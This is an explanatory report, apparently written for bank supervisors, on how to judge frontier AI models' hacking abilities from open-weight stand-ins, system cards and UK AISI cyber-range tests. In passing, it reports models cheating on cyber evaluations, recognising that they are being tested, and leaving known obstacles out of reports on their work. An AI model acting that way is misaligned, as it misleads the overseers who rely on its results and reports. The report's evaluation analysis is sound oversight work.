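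Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview stood out for raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. It can often write an exploit to check that a suspected flaw is real. In one case from the review that supports the sceptics, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms on curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data over networks, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but some of that rise may reflect spending, because Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free use into the programme.

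The small-model tests are good evidence that many models can now recognise flaws, but they provide no evidence about building exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was clearest. For a supervisor, this suggests that banks should expect attackers to know about more flaws than before, whichever model they use, and that the closed model adds danger mostly through the number of those flaws it can turn into attacks.

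### Long attacks and near misses

A real attack on a company takes many steps, and one failure can end it. This makes the overall success rate a treacherous number. Take an attack with 32 steps, and assume that the steps are independent and equally hard. A model that succeeds at each step with probability *p* completes the attack with probability *p*^32:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
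|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

An overseer that runs the 90% model ten times has a 71% chance of seeing no complete attack. It might then report that the open model cannot complete the attack and that the closed one is unlikely to be much better, even though a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually succeed.

Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points, but it cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten and amounts to about 417 points on CAISI's scale. Developers may need a few months or much longer to cover that distance. The calculation shows that the overseer can't tell from the overall success rate how much of the distance remains, because a 90% model and a far weaker one both score close to zero.

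The effect shows up in real tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, completed a 32-step simulated attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If the steps were equal and independent, Kimi K3 would have succeeded at about 93% of them and the closed models at nearly 99%. ExploitBench also has a threshold, because it reserves its highest grade for exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 managed this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models managed it for 20 on average. Going by that grade alone, an overseer would have put Kimi K3's ability at zero. But ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, and there Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi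 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

So the overseer should record how far each run gets. But real steps vary in difficulty, and a model may stall at the same one every time. UK AISI points out that it can't tell from progress alone whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. The overseer can partly address this by starting some runs after the difficult step. If the open model does well from there, a closed model that can complete that one step could go much further.

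### Errors in each direction

Weak elicitation, like lag and thresholds, leads the overseer to underestimate the closed model. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The token budget can have a much larger effect. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. This is more than any of the gaps in the table above, so giving the stand-in a small token budget can cause a larger underestimate than its lag behind the closed model.

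Errors in the other direction come mostly from tasks that are easier than they look. The small-model tests are one example, because the researchers had isolated the relevant code in advance. Another is CyberGym, where a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to find an input that crashes the program. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where the model also has to build the attack, GLM-5.3 was behind both. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly saturated CyberGym, which would make a lead on it weak evidence of greater ability.

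A model may also have seen the tasks, or something very like them, during training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own unpublished software test it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. In the table of CAISI's scores, GLM-5.2 is within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 36 points behind on the unpublished one. Contamination may not explain all of that difference, since the two tests involve different work. Models can also cheat, and UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

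These errors don't reliably cancel out, because they affect different tasks. Short tasks built on published flaws tend to make the stand-in look better than it is, while long attacks tend to exaggerate the gap between it and the closed model. A supervisor that needs a single estimate of a closed model's ability to carry out a whole attack should assume that its stand-in result is too low. If it has only short public tasks, it should also be suspicious of good results.

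### A floor under the estimate

A stand-in test directly measures what the open model can do, regardless of how well it predicts the closed model's capabilities. If the open model can carry out an attack, so can anyone with the weights, suitable chips and a similar setup. No developer can withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. The overseer can therefore treat the result as a lower bound on what attackers can already do, without extrapolating.

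Open-weight models set a high floor for capability by late 2026. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in the source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the model worked autonomously and that Firefox has more than 200 million users. Even a bank that installs every Firefox update on the day it arrives would have been exposed until the fixes were sent out.

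In June a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Cost is only a small obstacle. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models they resembled.

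A floor on capability does not predict how much harm will follow, which depends partly on a firm's exposure and defences. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had changed in the month since its release. Epoch AI's cyber index puts it somewhat lower, at 160 against 165. By the end of October, after a rush of critical flaws and reported hacks, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. He noted that the Firefox exploit also needed a victim to visit a malicious website, and that finding an exploit is one step among several. A supervisor can still require banks to defend against at least that level of capability immediately, before anyone settles how much more the closed model can do.

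## Relying on the developer's own results

Testing a stand-in gives a lower bound on the closed model's capabilities. To learn how far the model exceeds that bound, an overseer can turn to its developer. The developer has the first measurements, can switch off the safeguards and can use as much computing time as it likes. But it also chooses the tests and decides what to publish about a product it sells.

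### What goes into a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview appeared on the day of the announcement, and seven of its more than 240 pages deal with hacking. Staff tested several snapshots, copies of the model from different points in training, as well as a helpful-only version. In-house specialists wrote up the findings, colleagues commented, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on what the results meant for its risk assessment.

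The card reports three hacking tests. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a set taken from hacking competitions. Mythos Preview solved all 35 in each of ten attempts, so Anthropic no longer considers the test informative. On CyberGym, the test of known flaws on which GLM-5.3 later did well, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of 1,507 flaws with one attempt at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the third test, the model had to build attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser.

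OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, follows the danger thresholds in the company's own safety policy. For each kind of danger, it separates the tests that informed the rating from those included only for information, so a supervisor can see which results mattered to the decision. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI as rating both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines Critical as meaning that a model, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them with nobody directing the work. The rating is a judgment on a whole body of tests, and a bank can't compare it with its own systems.

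The GPT-6.2 card also contains unflattering results. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and early versions yielded more easily to users trying to bypass the safeguards. An overseer can usually believe such admissions, since a developer gains little by inventing them.

Much of a model card rests on the developer's judgement. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many clearly scored tests, so Anthropic relied more on trends and staff impressions, and acknowledged that these were subjective. One question was whether AI had started to speed up AI research. Anthropic's index of general ability had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when Anthropic took the change to have started. The company concluded that human researchers had produced the gain, mainly because the people involved said so in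 interviews. It called this the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the research details were commercially sensitive. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* highlights a separate survey of 18 staff, in which one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

### Which version, in which setup

Some of the early argument about Mythos Preview came from people comparing different versions without realising it. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version, which was about as good at hacking as the public model GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's members received a much stronger version in April. Anthropic ran its longer biology exercises on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated tests to show that the final model was comparable.

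By November, Anthropic had given one underlying model two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the public version and has strong safeguards for hacking and biology. The Fable scores on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, come from runs with safeguards on unless a note states otherwise. On a hacking test, such a score is evidence of how much of the model's ability the public can use, while the Mythos score is evidence of the most the model can do.

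The test setup in the Mythos Preview card may understate the model's hacking ability in some ways and overstate it in others. Anthropic ran the hacking tests at the default level of effort and with extended reasoning off, although the model had a tool for thinking between steps. More effort might have raised the scores. But the Firefox test was easier than a real attack because the target lacked several of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which confines a successful attack to a small part of the computer.

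In that test the model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and tried five times from each group to build an attack that ran its own code. Carlini and colleagues reported 181 working exploits in 250 attempts (72%) and partial success in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had earlier produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. But nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, so the 72% measures how reliably Mythos Preview finds a weak point and uses it. A supervisor would be badly wrong to read it as the share of Firefox flaws that the model can exploit. Counting runs both with and without those two flaws available, the model used only four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one, and did so unreliably.

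Published scores also change. Anthropic later raised its CyberGym score for Opus 4.6 from 67% to 74%, according to Epoch AI's notes. If the figure for Mythos Preview stayed at 83%, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 16 points to 9. OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing the card, because it had configured the tests wrongly. A supervisor that bases a requirement on a card should keep a dated copy and check the change log before quoting a number.

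### What an outsider can check

An overseer without the model can still check some of the claims, at least in part:

| Claim about Mythos Preview | What an outsider can do | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| It reproduced 83% of the flaws in CyberGym | Run the public test on Opus 4.6 and compare the result with Anthropic's | That Mythos Preview got its score in the same setup |
| It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD | Read the patch and reproduce the crash | That the search cost under $20,000 and needed no human help after the first instruction |
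| It found thousands of other serious flaws | Wait for the patches | The number and severity until then |
| It wrote 181 exploits for Firefox 147 | Rebuild the test from the patched flaws and try other models on it | The count |
| Human researchers produced its jump in general ability | Nothing | Anthropic's interviews with its own staff |

A supervisor can first test the developer's older models itself and compare the results with the published scores. This check is underrated and takes few resources. If the scores match, the supervisor has some reason to trust the developer's methods, and if they differ, it can ask the developer why.

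Anthropic published hashes of its reports on some flaws that it could not yet describe publicly. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different hash. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw. The report on a flaw disclosed to them on 7 April could therefore come as late as 20 August, three months after Elderson told banks to treat even minor flaws as urgent. Once a report is released, anyone can check that it matches the hash published in April. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw is serious, and hashes for a few showcased flaws can't confirm a total in the thousands.

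To support the total, Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. On that basis, Carlini and colleagues projected more than a thousand further critical flaws. With 198 reports, random error on the 89% is only about four percentage points either way. The choice of reports is a bigger worry, because Anthropic sent the ones with the highest severity to the reviewers first. If the model rates clearly severe flaws more accurately than borderline ones, agreement on the remaining reports will be lower.

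Memory flaws, which make up most of the findings, are easier to confirm. An automatic tool detects when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, so a crash under that tool is strong evidence of a real error. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and Mozilla confirmed all of them.

### What the software's makers found

The people who maintain a program can judge a model's report about it without access to the model. In June, Epoch AI collected accounts from organisations that had used Mythos Preview. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, but hadn't seen it find any new kind of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Amazon Web Services reported improvements to some of its best-tested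 code.

Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare both saw the model chain minor flaws into a serious attack. This supports a claim about exploits, where the developer's evidence is otherwise hard to check. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to build complete attack chains had concerned them most in Anthropic's internal tests.

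Most of these witnesses belonged to Anthropic's programme and had free use of the model. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against the attacks it described. The lead maintainer of curl was the least impressed, but curl is a hard test because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code. Anyone who judged the model by curl alone would underestimate what it could find in the average bank's software, which nobody has examined nearly as closely.

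Public vulnerability records offer a broader check, because each recorded flaw gets a standard identifier, called a CVE number, that outsiders can count. Epoch AI found that the count at 21 organisations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. This fits Anthropic's account, but extra spending on searching could also explain it. If the organisations had searched 3.6 times as hard with older models and found as many flaws per unit of effort as before, the May figure would be the same. To tell these explanations apart, an overseer would need to know how much each organisation spent on searching before and after April.

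The results in a more recent announcement vary in how easily outsiders can check them. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) lists the main figures. OpenAI reported that the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla reportedly credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159, which anyone can look up. OpenAI also reported working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same research harness. An outsider can't repeat that comparison without the model and the harness. The exploit figure would be more useful to a supervisor, because it describes the step from finding a flaw to attacking it.

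### The sceptics

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* collected their views a week after the announcement. Alex Stamos, of the security startup Corridor, called the framing a "marketing schtick". The investor Ramez Naam thought Mythos Preview was a fairly normal release, "advancing capabilities but not bending the curve". Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE had shown the flaws to small open models, argued that the system around a model mattered more than the model.

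Naam's claim is the easiest to test, and the later evidence on exploits is against it. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, and the UK's AI Security Institute found significant improvement on long simulated attacks. Fort's case is stronger, since curl's experience suggests that good tools had already closed much of the gap in finding flaws. Stamos was talking about motive, which no test of the model can settle, because a company can market a model by making true claims about it.

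Sceptics also argued that the predicted disaster had not arrived. By 1 June, Reuters was calling the fears apparently overstated (Foo, 2026, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*), and GPT-5.5 had gone on public sale without a catastrophe. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The fear in April was about attackers having Anthropic's model, and Anthropic had kept it from them. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and was clearly worse at building exploits. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is better evidence for the sceptics, because anyone could download that model, but the critical flaws and reported hacks of October make even that month hard to interpret.

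The sceptics were largely right about finding flaws, and right that Anthropic's own account should not have been enough, but they were wrong about exploiting flaws. A supervisor that dismissed the warning in April because of AISLE's test would have missed the part about exploitation, which turned out to be the best supported.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A developer can advertise a model by saying it is too dangerous to sell. The danger also gives the developer a respectable reason to choose its customers, and may win it influence over the rules that follow. But admitting to dangerous capabilities can bring regulation, and the developer's own safety policy may then restrict its work. When OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level, its policy required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused work that did not comply.

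These pressures affect different claims, sometimes in the same document. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic described the model's hacking ability as a step change and rated the risk of catastrophe as low. Anthropic restricted the model even though its formal safety policy did not require it to. An overseer therefore can't adjust everything a developer publishes in the same way. It should look for exaggeration where the developer describes a skill that it sells, and for understatement where a model falls just short of a threshold that would cost the developer money to cross.

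### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, worked out when an audience should treat silence as bad news. In a simple example, a test scores a model's danger from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The developer knows the score, wants to look safe, can prove the result at no cost and cannot lie. If the overseer assumes that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer with a score below 50 does better by publishing. The silent ones then have an average of 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish as well. This continues until only a developer with a score of 100 has no reason to publish, so the overseer can treat silence as a score of 100.

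These conditions are hard to meet, and most of them fail when the model is restricted. A developer can't prove a score to people who can't run the model. Publishing results can also do harm, since details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. And the overseer has to know whether the developer wants to seem dangerous or safe, but a developer may want to seem dangerous to customers and safe to regulators.

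The developer also may not have run the test, especially if it concerns banks. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose the overseer thinks there is an even chance that the developer has no result. If the developer stays silent, the overseer can't tell whether it has a bad result or none. The process then stops at a score of 100 × (2 − √2), or about 59. Developers with worse scores stay silent, and the overseer's best estimate for a silent developer is also about 59. Silence therefore raises the estimate from 50 to about 59, rather than to 100 as under the original conditions.

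The argument is somewhat stronger when a developer drops a test that it reported for its previous model, because it clearly knows how to run that test. The reason may still be innocent. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it might stop reporting hacking puzzles because Mythos Preview had solved nearly all of them. When a test is missing, it is therefore sensible for the overseer to ask the developer for the result.

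### How much a reassurance is worth

Suppose a supervisor thinks it equally likely that a model can and cannot carry out a certain attack on a bank. The developer then states that it cannot. If the developer would issue that statement 95% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the probability that it is true is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

The statement has raised the supervisor's confidence from 50% to 61%, which is hardly enough to justify relaxing a requirement. Most of the 60% may come from honest failures rather than lies. For example, a poor harness or a small budget can make a capable model look incapable. Reassuring results are also weaker evidence because models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour or a poor score in a test may not carry over to real use.

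With the same figures, a refusal to reassure is much more informative than a reassurance. This developer would withhold the statement that its model can't carry out the attack 5% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. If the supervisor asks and gets no reassurance, its belief that the model can't carry out the attack should fall from 50% to about 11%. This inference holds only if the developer has tested for the attack and has no other reason to keep quiet, so a supervisor should first ask whether a test exists and then ask a specific question. Few bank supervisors can insist on an answer, though the EU's AI Office has powers to request information from developers.

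### The biology threshold

A real example of such a reassurance comes from biology. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it gives people with basic technical training significant help in making known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it gives, for instance, a team with expert backing significant help in creating new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

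Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview had reached the lower threshold, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold. Experts who worked with the model found it strong at pulling together published research but poor at telling feasible new ideas from infeasible ones. Anthropic also ran a trial in which biology PhDs drew up catastrophic scenarios. Neither the participants nor a model working alone produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible plans.

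Interpreting the threshold also required judgement. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, "significant help" already described Mythos Preview and many other models, and it expected to rewrite the definition. The company wrote the threshold, interpreted it, ran the tests and decided the result. Its less literal reading is reasonable, because a threshold that every good search tool crosses would be useless. But outsiders have no scale for measuring how close the model came to the threshold.

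In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The results for Mythos Preview give some grounds for that doubt. The model already did well on nearly all the automated tests of knowledge about existing weapons, so those tests can show little further improvement. The scenario trial has the opposite weakness, because every plan failed and a model can improve a great deal before one succeeds. Anthropic's judgement is decent evidence about Mythos 5.2 but much weaker evidence about the next model.

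Mowshowitz noted that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests and made small progress on the hardest. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) contains similarly mixed results from outside OpenAI. When a generally stronger model scores lower, an overseer should ask whether the test setup changed before concluding that the model is less dangerous.

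### Reporting standards and penalties

A developer could fix some of these problems by reporting more. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test represents, how they scored it, which version of the model they used and with what tools, how well people do on the same tasks, and how the results affected their decision. An overseer could use most of the same questions for hacking tests. Anthropic's account of the Firefox test would do quite well on them, since it gives the number of attempts and names the missing defences.

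STREAM is voluntary, though, and can only improve how a test is described. A developer could follow the standard and still use an easy test or publish a wrong number. No reader would notice the wrong number without access to the logs or the model.

Legal penalties address false statements more directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about that risk or how they manage it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters because an employee may be the only person who can tell that a published result is wrong.

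The law has large gaps for a bank supervisor. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and most attacks on a bank do far less harm. It covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a developer's misleading statement about how much its model helps human criminals might fall outside the ban. The law also exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, and it lets developers black out details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

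The exemption for good faith is fair, but it means the law does not address the most common errors. Suppose deliberate shading accounts for 20 of the 60 percentage points in the earlier example, and honest mistakes for the other 40. A law that ended all the shading would raise the chance that a reassurance is correct from 61% to 70%. Testing good enough to end all the honest mistakes would raise it to 83%, even if the shading continued.

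## Relying on outside testers who have access

Outside testers do not sell the model, so there is less reason to doubt their results than the developer's. But they work on terms the developer sets, and the overseer usually sees only what they publish.

### What passes between developer, tester and overseer

The developer gives the tester access to a version of the model, usually over the internet, along with some information about it. The tester brings its own tasks, harness and specialists, and reports to the developer, often before the model is released. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees three jobs for outside testers: confirming that the developer's tests were sound, checking its claims with independent methods, and adding skills or staff that it lacks. Independent methods are the most useful to an overseer, because a tester that only repeats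 the developer's tests may repeat any mistakes in them.

UK AISI, part of the British government's technology department, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including the risks of foreign AI systems. Among private testers, the non-profit METR measures how much general work a model can do by itself, and the company Irregular specialises in tests of models' hacking abilities.

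The overseer learns much less than the developer knows. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers often get only black-box access and information they can't verify. They may also have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which protect the developer's secrets but can stop testers from telling an overseer exactly how a test failed.

Short deadlines are a particular problem for hacking tests, because a single attack can take many hours. UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and the model's median attack on the institute's hardest network took 15.4 hours. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours, so four days would have allowed only two such runs in a row. A tester can run many copies at once, but if they all fail for the same reason, the tester has little time to fix the setup and try again. Short deadlines therefore tend to make models look weaker than they are.

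### "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's most relevant tests for a bank supervisor use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can try to attack. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the multi-step test, in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The seven unfinished runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than half of the test. The model also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

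Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

UK AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. The test ranges had no defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The April result therefore gave a bank supervisor better evidence about a bank's small suppliers than about the bank itself.

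The result was also out of date within weeks. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a checkpoint of Mythos Preview from later in its development. That checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, the same score as the earlier Mythos Preview. Supervisors in April were therefore reading results for the weaker version, which is the confusion between versions that Epoch AI described. The institute had accurately reported on the model it was given, but an overseer needs to know whether other people were using that same model.

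### What more tokens buy

UK AISI plots the average number of steps a model completes on "The Last Ones" against the number of tokens it has used. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest models improve rapidly beyond a million tokens. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens.

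If a model's score has stopped rising as the testing budget grows, a larger budget probably won't help unless something else in the setup changes. If the score is still rising when the tester reaches the budget limit, it partly reflects that limit. The overseer should then treat the score as a lower bound, because a well-funded attacker can spend more.

But testers also have a good reason to limit the token budget, because using the same limit for every model lets them compare models over several years. UK AISI's May analysis allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. Like Lyptus Research, the institute measured tasks by how long they take humans, and it estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes under this limit. In February the institute estimated that the time horizon of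 the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. For anyone planning defences, a doubling time of 4.7 months means tasks almost six times longer after a year, while 8 months means less than three times longer.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to show its limit. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that UK AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The trend also rests on few long tasks, and the institute has timed human experts on only some of them. An overseer can use fixed-budget results to judge the speed of progress, although UK AISI reported in July that raising the token limit changes how fast the frontier seems to move. To judge what a model can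 do now, the overseer should use the large-budget ranges.

### Reading a handful of runs

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. The April result of three successes is reasonably compatible with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%, a range called the 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 65%, the model would succeed three or fewer times about 2.5% of the time.

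| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Mythos Preview (April), "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint), "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "Zero Energy" | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, "Zero Energy" | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

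More runs narrow the interval slowly. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would still leave a range of 21% to 40%.

Luck could explain much of the large gap between the results for the two versions of Mythos Preview. Together they succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one never did, and this is better evidence of a real improvement.

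A supervisor also has to convert the success rate per attempt into the chance that an attacker eventually gets in. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83% (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). At the low end of the interval, 7% per attempt, the chance is 30%, and at the high end it is over 99%. The April result was therefore compatible with anything from a moderate risk to a near-certain break-in for a network that an attacker could try five times unnoticed.

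A model that fails ten out of ten attempts may still be able to do the task. If its true success rate were 26%, it would fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so an overseer who reads "0 of 10" as "cannot do it" may be wrong.

These calculations account only for chance variation between runs on the same network. They don't allow for a poor harness and can't show how the model would do on a different network. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes are good evidence that it can reliably break into "Zero Energy", but they are a sample of only one network for estimating what share of company networks it could break into.

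### "Zero Energy"

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could almost complete "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. UK AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. "Zero Energy" simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike earlier ranges, has no deliberate weak path for the model to find.

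The network had separate systems for managing accounts in its corporate, management and research parts, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. The testers told each model to obtain the hash of the password for the main administrator account in the research part, and gave it no further help.

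GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to last much longer.

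The models also succeeded in a way that UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A bank therefore can't assume it is safe just because its network has no known weak path.

The institute listed many ways in which the test differed from a real attack. Most of them probably made it easier:

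| Difference from an attack on a real company | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|
| The tester had switched off the model's safeguards | Easier than for a user of the public model |
| No people or AI responded to alarms | Easier |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outer machine | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects login details was off | Easier |
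| The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
| The goal was a single password hash | Easier than stealing money or data |
| The network had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems | Harder |
| No human guided the model, and a better harness or larger budget might have helped | Harder |
| The network used no cloud services | Unclear |

The router error matters most for interpreting the score. Every run used the same faulty network, so more runs would have repeated the error. A 100% success rate therefore does not show that the models would always get in from outside if the router worked properly. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the same range and never succeeded.

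UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) called the results a rapid advance since April. The institute also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for hacking. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organisations to reassess their risks. Both came out on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. Even when the arrangement was working well, the public and foreign supervisors who relied on published results got a warning only after the model was on sale.

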